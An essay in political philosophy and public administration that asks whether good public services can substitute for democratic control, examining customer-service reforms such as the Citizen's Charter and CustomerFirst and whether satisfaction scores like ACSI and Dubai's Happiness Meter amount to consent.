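In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), the philosopher Richard Arneson argues that a vote is a small share of power over other people. He thinks that nobody has a basic right to such power, and that we should grant it only where doing so produces the best results. We should therefore choose democracy if it protects people's fundamental rights and interests better than the alternatives do. Arneson believes that it often does, but if an autocracy protected them better, he would not consider it unjust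 merely for being undemocratic.

Arneson can also object to Pettit and Kolodny that, if Norland's elections led to worse hospitals and some patients died who would have lived in Sudland, it is not obvious that anyone should have to die so that others can have equal standing with their rulers. Kolodny can accept part of this objection. He says that a policy nobody could interpret as the people's will may still be correct, and may even be what representatives ought to pursue, but it would not be democratic. He is describing one value among several, whereas Arneson judges by results alone.

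The philosopher Jason Brennan doubts that voters get good results. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he divides citizens into "hobbits", who know and care little about politics, "hooligans", who follow it like biased sports fans, and "vulcans", who reason from evidence. He thinks most people are hobbits, hooligans or somewhere in between. They have little reason to improve, because becoming well informed takes effort and one vote hardly ever changes the result. Brennan compares voters to a jury that ignores the evidence. Their decisions bind everyone, and he argues that people should not have to submit to high-stakes decisions made so incompetently.

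He proposes epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. One version would require voters to pass an exam, and another would give extra votes to those who pass. One objection is that political knowledge is unevenly spread among social groups, so an exam would give more power to people who already have plenty of it. Another is that whoever writes the exam can abuse it. Both objections are serious, and the insurance argument strengthens them, since the people who fail the exam may be the ones who know first-hand what has gone wrong.

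Brennan has a good reply to the claim that democracy gives each person control. Each of some 210 million eligible American voters has only a 210-millionth of the voting power. A single Norlander cannot remove her government, and neither can a single Sudlander. But Pettit's contestation lets one person bring a case, and for Viehoff, equal votes matter because they give nobody more of a say than anyone else, however small everyone's share is. Brennan's argument is also not a defence of Sudland, since epistocracy would still leave some citizens able to remove the government.

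In *The China Model* (2015), Daniel Bell defends political meritocracy, in which the state selects its top leaders for ability and virtue and tests them over long careers, while people vote for local officials. He points out that electorates tend to neglect people who cannot vote, such as foreigners and future generations. A leader with no election to win could in principle serve them better. But selecting good leaders helps only as long as those who select them remain competent and honest. Bell admits that meritocracies are prone to corruption, rigid hierarchies and doubts about their legitimacy, and suggests that a referendum could help with the doubts. This seems to concede that good performance isn't quite enough. If people could never repeat the referendum, the next generation would have no say.

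### What makes people support a government?

The political scientist Bo Rothstein thinks that people care more about how a government treats them than about how it came to power. In *Creating Political Legitimacy* (2009), he argues that being allowed to vote may do little to reconcile the losers of an election to the result, while almost everyone deals with police, schools, hospitals and tax offices. He concludes that legitimacy depends mainly on impartial administration, in which officials ignore anything about a person that the law does not make relevant.

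His main statistical evidence comes from Bruce Gilley's *The Determinants of State Legitimacy* (2006), a study of 72 countries. Gilley measured legitimacy from surveys and from behaviour, such as how people protest and whether they pay taxes willingly. Good governance, a mixture of the rule of law, control of corruption and government effectiveness, predicted his measure more strongly than democratic rights did, though rights also counted. Similarly, Stefan Dahlberg and Sören Holmberg's *Democracy and Bureaucracy* (2014) found that, within democracies, government effectiveness did more to explain people's satisfaction with how democracy worked than the ideological match between voters and their representatives did.

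These findings are good evidence that people care about administration, but they do not show that people are indifferent to the power to correct it. Democracy and good governance often go together, so it is hard to separate their effects by comparing countries. The rule of law also usually includes independent courts, and a court that can overrule a minister gives citizens one of the things Sudland lacks. Impartial administration does not settle whether the rule itself is fair, as with Abu Dhabi's parking permits.

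An experiment by the economist Benjamin Olken comes closer to comparing Norland with Sudland. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010) describes 49 Indonesian villages that were choosing development projects, such as roads or wells. Some villages, selected at random, chose by direct vote, and the rest held the usual meetings, which few people attended. The two procedures led to fairly similar projects, but villagers who could vote were much more satisfied, and more of them expected to benefit. Voting once on a local project is very different from being able to remove a national government. Still, the result is hard to explain if people care only about what they receive.

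However, *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson et al., 2019) found that people's acceptance of a decision depended more on whether they got the outcome they wanted than on whether the procedure was fair. *Government Effectiveness and Support for Democracy* (Magalhães, 2014) found that effective government goes with more support for democracy in democracies and less in non-democracies. People may credit whatever system they live under for effective government. On balance, performance probably predicts everyday support better than procedure does, although procedure has its own effect.

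### Why support does not settle legitimacy

Even if Rothstein is entirely right about what people support, his account would explain how a government gets people to accept its rule, but not whether it has a right to rule them. Social scientists often use "legitimacy" to mean this acceptance, while philosophers use it to mean the right to rule. A government could have either without the other. If 90 percent of a population approved of a government that persecuted the remaining 10 percent, their approval would not make the persecution any more justified.

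Support can also be hard to interpret. Some Sudlanders may be afraid to criticise their rulers to a pollster. Others may know only what the rulers let them read. Norland's government might get worse ratings only because its opponents are free to publish its mistakes. On Pettit's view, even a sincere and well-informed Sudlander may be subject to a power she has never noticed, so asking how she feels would not reveal it.

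Public opinion still matters. If Sudlanders were miserable, that would count heavily against their rulers on any theory that takes results into account. If they freely said that they did not want elections, it would be arrogant to ignore them. But they might change their minds in ten years, and in Sudland they could not act on their new view.

### What is missing in Sudland?

So far we have assumed only that Norland and Sudland have identical services today. We can also suppose that their services will stay identical forever, because Sudland's rulers and all their successors will always happen to be wise and kind. No one could know this about a real country, but the assumption separates the view that the power to correct a government is valuable for its results from the view that it is valuable for its own sake.

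| Theory | Missing if services could diverge | Missing if services never diverge |
|---|---|---|
| Waldron's agency | An account the rulers owe to the people | The same |
| Pettit's non-domination | Shared control over the rulers' power | The same |
| Kolodny's and Viehoff's equality | Equal standing with the rulers | The same |
| Insurance | A quick way to end bad government | Nothing |
| Scharpf's two kinds of legitimacy | Input legitimacy, and perhaps institutions that secure good output | Input legitimacy |
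| Rothstein's impartiality | Possibly a safeguard for impartial administration | Nothing |
| Arneson's instrumentalism | A means of correction, if it would improve results | Nothing |
| Brennan's epistocracy | Correction by competent citizens | Nothing |
| Bell's meritocracy | Possibly explicit consent | Possibly explicit consent |

The entries for Pettit would change if something other than the rulers' kindness kept the services identical. Suppose the rulers had to respect everyone's basic liberties under a constitution they could not alter. They could no longer interfere at will, and much of the domination would disappear even without elections. Citizens would still need some way to enforce the constitution, though, and a court that could do so against the rulers would make Sudland more like Norland.

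The first column applies to real governments, and there even theories that judge governments only by results give people some reason to want a means of correction. Arneson and Brennan would withhold it from voters only if voters did more harm than good. The theories disagree more sharply about how much good service people should give up for it. Given estimates of p and r, we can use the insurance argument to calculate how much better Sudland's services would have to be before a sensible person would move there. Pettit and Kolodny offer no such figure, and a Sudlander with a sick child could reasonably ask them for one before she gave up a better hospital.

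## What changed when governments began to treat citizens as customers?

Citizens who can vote their government out may still wait months for a driving licence. In the 1980s and 1990s, elected governments in Britain, New Zealand, the United States and elsewhere concluded that elections did little to speed up public offices and that business methods might do more. The political scientist Christopher Hood gave this movement its usual name, New Public Management, in *A Public Management for All Seasons?* (1991).

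Under the seven doctrines Hood listed, governments should put professional managers in charge of public bodies, measure performance against explicit standards, and control results instead of procedures. They should also break large departments into smaller units, make the units compete, copy private-sector management and keep spending down. Hood thought these doctrines mainly served efficiency, though governments also need to be honest, fair and able to cope in a crisis. He noted that the reformers took an honest civil service for granted.

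David Osborne and Ted Gaebler, a writer and a former city manager, made the best-known American case for treating citizens as customers in *Reinventing Government* (1992). They wanted governments to concentrate on "steering" (deciding policy) and leave more of the "rowing" (delivering services) to others. They argued that public offices neglect their users because the money comes from a legislature, so managers try to please the legislature. Where possible, they wanted funding to follow users' choices, so that an office nobody chose would lose its budget.

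Reformers relied on four main instruments, and a different person can act when each one fails:

| Instrument | Example | Who can act on a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Service standard | A tax office promises to answer letters within 15 days | The user, by complaining |
| Choice | Parents choose a school, and funding follows the pupil | The user, by going elsewhere if there is room |
| Target | A minister tells an agency to decide cases within 50 days | The minister |
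| Contract | A council pays a firm to collect rubbish | The council |

Targets and contracts may improve a service a great deal, but they work through upward accountability, meaning that the provider answers to the public body that set them. A resident whose rubbish hasn't been collected has no contract with the firm responsible, and has to persuade the council to enforce its contract.

### The Citizen's Charter

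John Major's government published the Citizen's Charter in July 1991. It required British public services to publish standards, report how well they met them, offer choice where they could, and put things right for individual citizens when they failed. Separate charters followed for patients, parents, rail passengers, taxpayers and others.

The Patient's Charter guaranteed admission to hospital within two years of joining a waiting list, and promised anyone who complained a written reply from the hospital's chief executive. British Rail offered vouchers to passengers whose trains were more than an hour late. From 1993, taxpayers could take a complaint about delay or rudeness to an independent adjudicator, who could recommend compensation. The adjudicator could not consider whether taxes were too high, and disputes about how much someone owed still went to a tribunal.

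Most of the charter standards were promises by managers and ministers rather than legal rights. A patient still waiting after 25 months could complain to the hospital, her MP or the health ombudsman, but she could not normally get a court to order the operation.

### Executive Order 12862

The American version came two years later. Clinton (1993), in *Executive Order 12862*, told federal agencies to provide service "equal to the best in business". Their eight duties included surveying their customers, publishing standards, measuring results against those standards, offering choices and providing a way to deal with complaints. Agencies had to report on their surveys to the president within six months and publish customer service plans within a year. They also had to use their findings on customer satisfaction when judging managers and allocating money.

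Poor survey results could therefore have consequences for a manager, but customers could not impose them. Clinton required a way to address complaints but did not specify who would decide them or what a successful complainant would receive. Under Section 5, the order is for internal management and creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Clinton (1995), in *Memorandum on Customer Service*, announced that customers had for the first time "been told what they have a right to expect", but a person who received less could not use the order to sue.

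The order also defined a customer as someone "directly served by a department or agency". A factory that applies to an environmental agency for a permit is clearly a customer. It is less clear whether a family living downwind is one, but the agency could include them, because the order required it to identify the customers it *should* serve as well as those it already served.

### Exit and voice

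In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways customers can respond to bad service. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and press for improvement, which he called voice. Exit takes little effort where there are rivals, and a firm soon notices falling sales, though it may have to guess the cause. Voice takes more effort, but customers can use it to explain what is wrong. Loyalty may keep people in an organisation long enough to try voice.

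Hirschman saw that exit can make things worse for those who stay. Nigeria's railways faced competition from lorries and still performed badly. The state covered the railways' losses, so losing business did not worry their managers much, and the customers who would have complained most had already switched to road.

The same thing could happen at a school with 200 families, 20 of whom go to meetings and write to the governors. If those 20 move to a better school, the first school loses a tenth of its pupils and nearly all its critics. Losing a tenth of the budget as well would give the head teacher a reason to improve the school, but if the government makes up the shortfall, she has less reason to improve it than before the families left.

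Much of what the state does allows no exit. A benefit claimant cannot take her claim to a rival department, and a taxpayer cannot switch to another country's tax authority without moving there. Critics conclude that the customer model weakens voice without supplying exit. They argue that it encourages people to act like shoppers, whose power comes mostly from being able to shop elsewhere, and to complain about how staff carried out a policy rather than about the policy itself.

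This criticism is only partly right. Choice of school or hospital gives a real exit to people who live near more than one, and a good complaints procedure makes some kinds of voice easier, since phoning about a lost form takes less effort than writing to an MP. The criticism is more convincing about voice on policy, but even there it is hard to test, because we don't know how many people who filled in a survey would otherwise have joined a campaign.

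### What a customer cannot do

The word "customer" leaves out the power a government agency can have over the people it serves. The UK's Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) reports almost 100 million "customer transactions" in a year in its business plan for 2025 to 2026. Some of these customers have epilepsy, diabetes, glaucoma or another condition that may affect their driving. They have to tell the agency, and they risk a fine of up to £1,000 if they don't, according to GB News' *DVLA to launch changes to medical driving licence service impacting 900,000 drivers*. The agency's Drivers Medical service then decides whether they can keep their licences.

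Unlike most shops, the state can compel people to deal with it, and sometimes it should refuse what they want. A driver with failing eyesight would probably be most satisfied if the agency renewed her licence the same day, but that would be a bad decision. If the agency refuses, she needs a fair hearing more than good customer service. In England and Wales she can appeal to a magistrates' court, a right that comes from road traffic law, not from the customer model.

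Customers also do not decide what a public service is for. A driver with epilepsy generally has to go a year without a seizure before she can drive again. She can ask the agency, as its customer, to apply that rule promptly and politely, but she needs her rights as a citizen to argue that a year is too long. A cyclist who has never held a licence is also a citizen and can argue that it is too short. Robert and Janet Denhardt argued in *The New Public Service* (2000) that officials should help citizens work out their shared interests through discussion, because adding up individual customers' wants will not produce them.

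Treating payment as a purchase also overlooks people like the cyclist, who benefits from the medical checks although the agency does not directly serve her. Taxpayers fund schools after their own children have left, and benefits they hope never to claim. They have an interest in whether these services are generous or wasteful, but a survey of users would leave them out.

Citizens can also act together. In *Citizens and Consumers* (2005), Joel Aberbach and Tom Christensen contrasted the citizen, who belongs to a political community and shares in its decisions, with the consumer, who pursues individual wants. If 5,000 drivers with epilepsy complain separately about the same rule, the agency can answer each one without changing the rule, and the drivers may never learn how many others complained. An epilepsy charity that brought them together could take the issue to Parliament.

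Jane Fountain argued in *Paradoxes of Public Sector Customer Service* (2001) that customer service in government could increase political inequality even while it improved some services. Firms divide their customers into groups and often give better service to the more valuable ones. Governments are supposed to treat people as equals, but an office that tries to please its customers may favour those who are best at making demands.

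A council can keep its service promises and still serve neighbourhoods unequally. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 100 potholes each, and the council promises to fix every pothole within a week of a report. Residents of one neighbourhood report 80 and residents of the other report 20. The council fixes every reported pothole on time, which leaves 20 in the first neighbourhood and 80 in the second.

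Many people are also uncomfortable with being called customers. *Creating Citizen-Consumers* (2007), by John Clarke, Janet Newman and colleagues, reports on health, policing and social care in England. Few of the people asked saw themselves as consumers or customers of these services. More thought of themselves as patients, service users, or members of the public or of a local community. The objection still comes up. When the Government Digital Service's *CustomerFirst* (2026) introduced a new unit of that name, one reader commented, "We're not selling an optional product". Another disliked the emphasis on citizens because residents who are not citizens also use public services.

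### The case for treating people as customers

Defenders of the customer model can reply that critics compare it with a kind of citizenship most people never had. Before the Patient's Charter, a patient who had waited 25 months for an operation might have had nothing to prove that the wait was too long. Afterwards, she could point to a published limit and demand an explanation from a named person. She had little chance of shaping health policy before or after the charter, and she wanted the hospital to give her a date for her operation.

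People can use a complaints procedure to get individual mistakes corrected, such as a lost file, which they cannot do through an election. These procedures are most useful to people who have no lawyer and do not know an MP. People kept the vote when they gained them, so the customer role may just have added to what citizens already had.

Published standards can also strengthen the citizen's role. Once a government announces a two-year limit on hospital waits, newspapers and opposition parties can report how often hospitals break it, and patients who think two years is disgraceful can campaign for a shorter limit. Bovens would not count publication alone as accountability, but a parliament with the power to question ministers can use what they publish.

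I think the defenders are right that ordinary users gained something. How much they gained depended on whether someone independent could enforce the standards, and most charters were weak on this. Ministers could also rewrite or drop a charter without asking the people it covered. In 1998, Tony Blair's government replaced the Citizen's Charter programme with one called Service First.

### CustomerFirst

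The British government returned to the idea in January 2026, when it launched a unit called CustomerFirst. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government customer services to be modernised with help of industry experts*, the unit would learn from the best private-sector customer service, including how companies use AI. Its director, Tristan Thomas, came from the online bank Monzo. Its first co-chair is Greg Jackson, chief executive of the energy supplier Octopus, where AI tools help draft 35% of customer emails.

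Octopus has a reason to answer those emails well, since unhappy customers can switch to another supplier. DVLA, the unit's first partner, has no rival. CustomerFirst can copy Octopus's software and staffing, but the pressure to keep improving has to come from ministers, Parliament or the staff. Some has already come from MPs, who called the agency's operations "antiquated" in 2023 (Allott, 2026, *'Brits deserve better': DSIT launches CustomerFirst unit to transform public services*).

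The unit is working on Drivers Medical. The Government Digital Service's *Putting customers first* (2026) reports that the agency expects about 900,000 medical notifications this financial year and that the average wait for a decision consistently exceeds its 50-day target. Faster decisions could help people who drive for a living keep their jobs. Until recently, drivers could report most conditions only on paper. Many decisions also depend on information from doctors, and drivers often have to phone to find out what is happening.

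In what CustomerFirst calls its "NewCo" approach, a semi-autonomous team redesigns a whole service outside the department's usual systems. The Government Digital Service's *Testing a different way to improve complex public services* (2026) describes how teams ask which constraints are "genuinely fixed versus unchallenged", including those from policy, funding and governance. In Government Transformation's *Case study*, deputy director Tom Wynne-Morgan says the unit wants only a "minimum viable set of constraints", with further checks after a change is made.

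Checking afterwards is sensible for a new reminder letter, which staff can withdraw if it confuses people. It is riskier for a new way of deciding who may drive, because a driver could lose her job or a cyclist could be killed before anyone finds the mistake. The Government Digital Service says changes must keep all road users safe and the team will test improvements carefully before making wider changes. But some procedures that slow a department down also let outsiders challenge it, and a team looking for obstacles to remove may not always recognise them.

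According to the Government Digital Service, CustomerFirst's two-year pilot aims to transform services at up to four public bodies by March 2028, find out whether the NewCo approach works, and show value for money. Wynne-Morgan told Government Transformation that the unit was still choosing its main measures for DVLA and would publish them later. The unit had promised to announce more partners over the summer and autumn of 2026, but none of the posts it lists up to September announces a second partner.

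The unit answers to the leaders of the Government Digital Service, who answer to ministers, who answer to Parliament. Ian Murray, the minister who launched CustomerFirst, promised the Commons annual updates on the government's wider digital plans, as The Stack reported. In July 2026 the government broke up his department and moved the Government Digital Service to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). That department's *Launch of new National Cloud Infrastructure Programme* names Stephanie Peacock as Minister for Digital Government. MPs can still demand the updates, but they will have to ask a minister who did not promise them.

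### American orders since 2021

American presidents also kept returning to customer service. *Government Customer Service Policies & Requirements*, a federal list of the main documents, includes another presidential order from 2011. In December 2021 Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14058, which defined customer experience as the public's perceptions of and satisfaction with its dealings with government. He gave agencies specific tasks, such as letting people renew passports online. The State Department opened online renewal to the general public in 2024. Congress then passed the Government Service Delivery Improvement Act, which Biden signed in January 2025. It requires the government to put senior officials in charge of improving services, and a later president cannot repeal it by order.

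Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14338, *Improving Our Nation Through Better Design*, in August 2025. It created a National Design Studio in the White House to make government websites and offices easier to use and more attractive. Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, became the studio's head. Trump's order did not revoke Biden's. Both orders, like Clinton's, state that they create no enforceable rights.

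| Initiative | To whom it answers | Measures of success | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CustomerFirst | The Government Digital Service, then ministers and Parliament | Up to four services transformed by March 2028, evidence about the NewCo approach, value for money | Pilot under way; DVLA measures promised |
| Biden's 2021 order | The president, largely through the White House budget office | Completion of listed improvements, and users' feedback | Not revoked by the 2025 order |
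| Trump's 2025 order | The White House chief of staff, then the president | Initial improvements by 4 July 2026 | The studio's temporary organisation expires in August 2028 |

In each case users give feedback and someone else decides what to do about it. Calling citizens customers does not rule out stronger oversight. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* also calls benefit claimants "customers", and the office can investigate the benefits department and report to Parliament.

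Average waiting times would show whether Drivers Medical makes decisions sooner, and satisfaction scores might show whether drivers find the process less stressful. Neither would show how often the agency wrongly takes away a licence. The share of refusals that drivers overturn on appeal would be a better guide to that, provided drivers know they can appeal and can afford to.

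## Can a satisfaction score stand in for consent?

Governments that treat citizens as customers usually track satisfaction scores, which summarise how pleased users say they are with a service. Leaders like to publicise the good ones. In October 2026 the ruler of Dubai announced that the UAE had come first in a consultancy's survey of 44 countries. According to WAM's *UAE ranks first globally in customer satisfaction with digital government services* (2026), 89% of participants there gave digital government services a high rating. In January 2025 a White House fact sheet on the Biden administration's record cited the largest four-year gain in satisfaction since the American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI) began covering federal services in 1999 (ACSI, 2025).

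Neither government claimed that user satisfaction amounted to the consent of the governed. But rulers who have never faced an election may be tempted to treat a high satisfaction score as the closest substitute.

### How the scores are made

ACSI is a private index that covers hundreds of companies as well as federal agencies. ACSI's *Satisfaction with Federal Government Drops Again* describes the people interviewed in 2019 as "users", chosen at random and contacted by email. They answer three main questions on a scale from 1 to 10: how satisfied they are overall, how the service compared with their expectations, and how close it came to their ideal. The score is a weighted average of these answers, rescaled so that straight 1s give 0 and straight 10s give 100.

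The federal score reached a 19-year high of 70.4 in 2025 (ACSI, *Citizen Satisfaction with Federal Government Climbs to Highest Score*, 2025). It fell to 68.6 in 2026, in a survey of 7,932 people (MeriTalk, *Federal Service Satisfaction Drops as Call Centers, Websites Lose Ground*, 2026). A score of 68.6 means that the average answer was about 7.2 out of 10, not that 68.6% of users were satisfied. The score is 67 if everyone answers 7, and also if half the users answer 10 and the other half answer 4.

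Dubai's Happiness Meter is simpler. *Smart Dubai Happiness Meter in Dubai, United Arab Emirates* (Geray, 2019) describes a screen where users can press a happy, neutral or unhappy face at a counter, on a website or in an app, and can add a comment. City leaders see the results in real time and can trace them to individual counters.

| | ACSI's federal score | Dubai's Happiness Meter |
|---|---|---|
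| Who answers | Randomly chosen users who reply | Users who choose to press a face |
| When | When ACSI contacts them | At the point of service |
| Scale | Three questions, each from 1 to 10 | Three faces |
| Published result | Weighted average, from 0 to 100 | Percentage |
| Citywide or governmentwide figure | 68.6 in 2026 | 96% in 2023 |

The Dubai figure comes from Digital Dubai's *Happiness Meter* page, which reports 58 million votes since 2015. Individual agencies publish newer figures. DEWA (2026), the emirate's electricity and water utility, reported 98.9% for 2025 on the government's Instant Happiness Index, and Dubai City Guide (2026) attributes the same figure to the Happiness Meter.

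The score also depends on how an office combines the answers. If 85 out of 100 people press the happy face, 10 the neutral one and 5 the unhappy one, the score is 85% if only happy votes count, and 90% if a neutral vote counts as half. For 2018, Smart Dubai, the office then in charge, gave a weight of 70% to votes at service centres and 30% to the interaction rate on digital channels (Smart Dubai, 2019). Different weights could have changed the result even with the same votes.

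The scores don't show that Dubai's services are nearly 50 percent better than Washington's, because the two offices ask different people different questions. A user may also hesitate to press the unhappy face while the clerk is watching.

Comparing agencies within one government is also hard, because some do work that people dislike. FedScoop's *Survey shows falling satisfaction with government services amid DOGE hangover* (2026) reports that the Treasury has the lowest ACSI score of any federal department, which ACSI links to tax collection. The national cemeteries run by the Department of Veterans Affairs scored 98 in 2025. In an earlier year of a separate Dubai index, Public Prosecution came last with 77.8%, according to Khaleej Times' *Dewa powers to top of Dubai happiness index*. A score of 98% for a prosecutor might be a sign that something was wrong.

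### Better than expected

ACSI's question about expectations reflects a theory called the expectancy-disconfirmation model, which marketing researchers developed to explain why shoppers are pleased or annoyed. People compare the service they got with the service they expected, and the gap affects their satisfaction. A simple version is

S = P + c(P − E),

where S is satisfaction, P is performance as the user sees it, E is what she expected, and c is how much the gap matters to her. Let c be one half. In a town where performance is 60 and people expected 40, satisfaction is 70. In another town performance is 70, but people expected 90, so satisfaction is only 60. The town with the worse service gets the better score.

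Early tests of the model used surveys, but people who are pleased may misremember what they expected. In *An Experimental Test of the Expectancy‐Disconfirmation Theory of Citizen Satisfaction*, Van Ryzin (2013) addressed this problem by randomly giving participants high or low expectations of a city's street cleaning and then randomly showing them good or bad results. Satisfaction depended on the gap between expectations and results, much as the model predicts. In *A replication of "an experimental test of the expectancy-disconfirmation theory of citizen satisfaction"*, Chen and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in Hong Kong and Shenzhen and got supporting results.

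Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu ran another three replications in 2017. FORRT's online record of replications classes the results as mixed in its entry *An Experimental Test of the Expectancy-Disconfirmation Theory of Citizen Satisfaction*. Two of the experiments reproduced the original findings. In the third, the researchers reversed the order and showed participants the performance before telling them what to expect. Participants then seemed to use this information to reinterpret what they had already seen. If this happens outside experiments, a government may be able to influence ratings after it has delivered the service.

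There is also a problem with the two towns. High expectations may make people see a service more favourably, as well as making them easier to disappoint. We can add this to the model as a term dE:

S = P + c(P − E) + dE.

If d equals c, the two effects of expectations cancel out, and the town with the better service gets the better score after all. In *Everything Is Relative*, Favero and Kim (2021) note that most studies in public administration find that expectations have little or no net effect on satisfaction. They suspect that poor measurement explains this finding, partly because researchers often don't separate what people think will happen from what they think should happen.

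The evidence suggests that low expectations can produce high satisfaction scores, but not that they explain any particular high score. Governments have some control over these expectations. A passport office that promises passports in ten weeks and delivers them in eight may please people more than one that promises four weeks and takes six. A government that controls the news can also keep people from learning that a neighboring country issues passports much faster.

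Better service can also raise expectations. ACSI suggested in 2026 that new call-centre technology might not be spreading through federal agencies fast enough to keep up with what people had come to expect. It listed higher expectations as one possible reason for a 9% fall in the Small Business Administration's score, although the agency had also lost about 43% of its staff.

### The people nobody asks

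Suppose 100,000 people are entitled to a benefit. The agency wrongly turns away 10,000 of them and pays the other 90,000. It surveys only the people it pays, and 95% say they are satisfied. The agency can truthfully publish a score of 95%, but only 85,500 people, or 85.5% of those entitled, were both paid and satisfied. The number who were paid correctly and satisfied may be lower, because some of the satisfied people may not know that their payments are too small.

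The agency can also improve its score by making more mistakes. Suppose it wrongly turns away another 5,000 people with complicated cases next year. These people tend to wait longest, so half of them would have been dissatisfied if the agency had paid them.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled to the benefit | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrongly turned away | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Paid | 90,000 | 85,000 |
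| Paid and satisfied | 85,500 | 83,000 |
| Published score | 95% | 97.6% |
| Share of those entitled who were paid and satisfied | 85.5% | 83% |

This can happen without the manager intending it. She might introduce a stricter identity check, see the score rise, and conclude that customers like the check.

Surveying everyone who applied would help, but rejected applicants will mostly be unhappy whether or not the agency was right to reject them, so someone also has to check a sample of the rejections. The survey would also miss people who never applied, perhaps because the form was too hard.

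A real survey has a similar gap. In 2024 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, wanted to know what state and local bodies thought of its grants process. ACSI reports that the survey went to 2,032 people who ran CDC-funded projects, and 947 replied. These people, whose applications had succeeded, gave the application process 65 out of 100, the lowest score for any part of the grants process.

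### When a score becomes a target

A fairly accurate measure may become much less accurate once people's careers depend on it. The best-known study of this in public services, *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, examined health targets in England. From 2001 to 2005 the government gave each hospital trust between zero and three stars, based largely on whether it met targets such as limits on waiting times. Ministers published the ratings, and chief executives of failing trusts could lose their jobs.

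The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% by the spring of 2004. But Bevan and Hood collected evidence of gaming, meaning that staff hit the target in ways that defeated its purpose. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them within four hours. Some brought in extra staff for the week when the government was measuring. An eye hospital met its target for new patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

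Bevan and Hood described two other ways in which targets go wrong. If the government raises next year's target whenever a hospital does well, managers have a reason to hold back this year. A uniform target also gives hospitals already above it no reason to improve further, and may even encourage the best performers to relax.

They argued that nobody could tell how much of the improvement was real, because the government had no systematic way of auditing the figures. There was a worrying gap in 2004–05, when the official data put 96% of emergency patients within the four-hour limit, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had been. The survey was useful partly because hospital managers' jobs did not depend on its results.

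Satisfaction scores can become targets too. From 2012, Medicare, the American health programme for older people, paid hospitals partly based on patient surveys that included questions about pain. Doctors worried that this pressured them to prescribe opioids. The agency in charge knew of no study showing that it did, but in 2016 it decided to stop using the pain questions to set payments.

Digital Dubai says that it did not set up the Happiness Meter to make agencies compete, and that it hides the names of other participants when it gives an agency its results. But Geray, who worked for the office that ran the meter, counts "healthy competition" among its benefits and calls the relative rankings an "incentive mechanism".

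The Dubai Government Excellence Programme runs a separate annual index that puts more pressure on agencies. The average agency score rose from 86% in 2022 to 93% in 2023, according to Gulf News' *Customer happiness ratings of Dubai Government entities jump to 93 per cent*. In 2024 the average was 93.8%, and every participating agency scored at least 90%, according to Al Bayan's *حمدان بن محمد :عندما يكون قائدك محمد بن راشد فإنك في مسيرة*. The crown prince congratulated the winners by name and told the programme to combine the ratings with its evaluations of agencies, according to Emirates 24/7's *Hamdan bin Mohammed approves results of 2024 Dubai Government Customer and Employee*.

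Service may have improved that much. Mystery shoppers, who pose as customers, gave agencies an average of 94.8% in 2023. But the same programme employs the shoppers and publishes their results, so their scores are a weaker check than the English patient survey. Beijing, too, ranks local officials partly on how satisfied residents are with the handling of their complaints.

### Satisfaction and consent

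In political philosophy, people consent to a government when they authorise it to rule them, usually on certain terms. John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that a person can do this tacitly, even just by travelling on a country's roads. If so, giving a licensing office a high satisfaction score might seem more than enough to count as consent.

David Hume had a good answer to Locke in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He compared a poor man who stays in his country to someone carried onto a ship while asleep. The man has not agreed to obey the captain just because he doesn't jump into the sea. Likewise, someone who needs a driving licence has to use the only office that issues them, so her satisfaction with the queue is not evidence that she accepts whoever runs the office.

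Hume's argument is also a problem for democracies. Hardly anyone has personally agreed to be governed, and people who voted for the losing party have, if anything, refused. An electorate has a collective and imperfect version of consent, because it can vote a government out and the government then has to leave.

Users of a service cannot refuse in this way. If everyone in Dubai pressed the unhappy face, officials would probably work hard to find out why, but the rulers would still be in power. A score of 96% also doesn't bind a ruler to anything. Voters give a government limited powers for a limited time, and a court may stop it from exceeding them. A ruler with a high score has agreed to no such limits, and can change the service or stop the survey.

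Satisfaction also mostly concerns how services are delivered, while people can give or withhold consent to a government's aims. The State Department scored 77 in the 2026 ACSI study, the highest of the departments and agencies included. ACSI credits the score to an online system that cut the time needed to renew a passport from about 40 minutes to 10. That autumn, Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (2026) reported that 42% of adults had a favourable view of the department and 33% an unfavourable one. Democrats' views of it had become more negative over the year in which its passport service improved. The ACSI and Pew figures are on different scales, but they suggest that people can like how a department renews passports and dislike other things it does.

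Scores also leave out people who have a stake in a policy but don't use the service, such as a cyclist who has never held a driving licence. Pew found that 56% of Americans had an unfavourable view of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that detains and deports immigrants. Most of them have probably never dealt with the agency and are judging what it does to other people on their behalf.

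Governments could fix some of this by asking everyone, as Pew does, and by asking about aims. That would produce a decent opinion poll, but better questions would not give people the power to refuse. They would have that power only if the ruler had to act on the answer. If a score below 50% forced him to resign, for example, the survey would be a kind of election, and who counted the responses would matter a great deal.

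ACSI's federal study does not measure approval of politicians or parties, though party loyalty probably affects the answers, according to a release republished in Futurum Group's *Citizen Satisfaction With Federal Government Services Drops to All-Time Low*. In 2026 Republicans gave federal services 72 and Democrats gave them 70. Americans were much less pleased with politics. Pew Research Center's *On the Country's 250th Anniversary, the American People Are in a Sour Mood* (2026) reports that most were dissatisfied with the way things were going. *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them* (Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders, 2026) reports distrust of what the government says about major issues, rather than opinions of its websites and call centres.

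### What scores are good for

A satisfaction meter is better than an election for finding faults in a service, such as a website that keeps crashing. A user can report a problem within a minute by pressing the unhappy face, and an official can see which counter or web page the complaint concerns. By the end of 2018, users of Dubai's meter had also left more than 650,000 comments.

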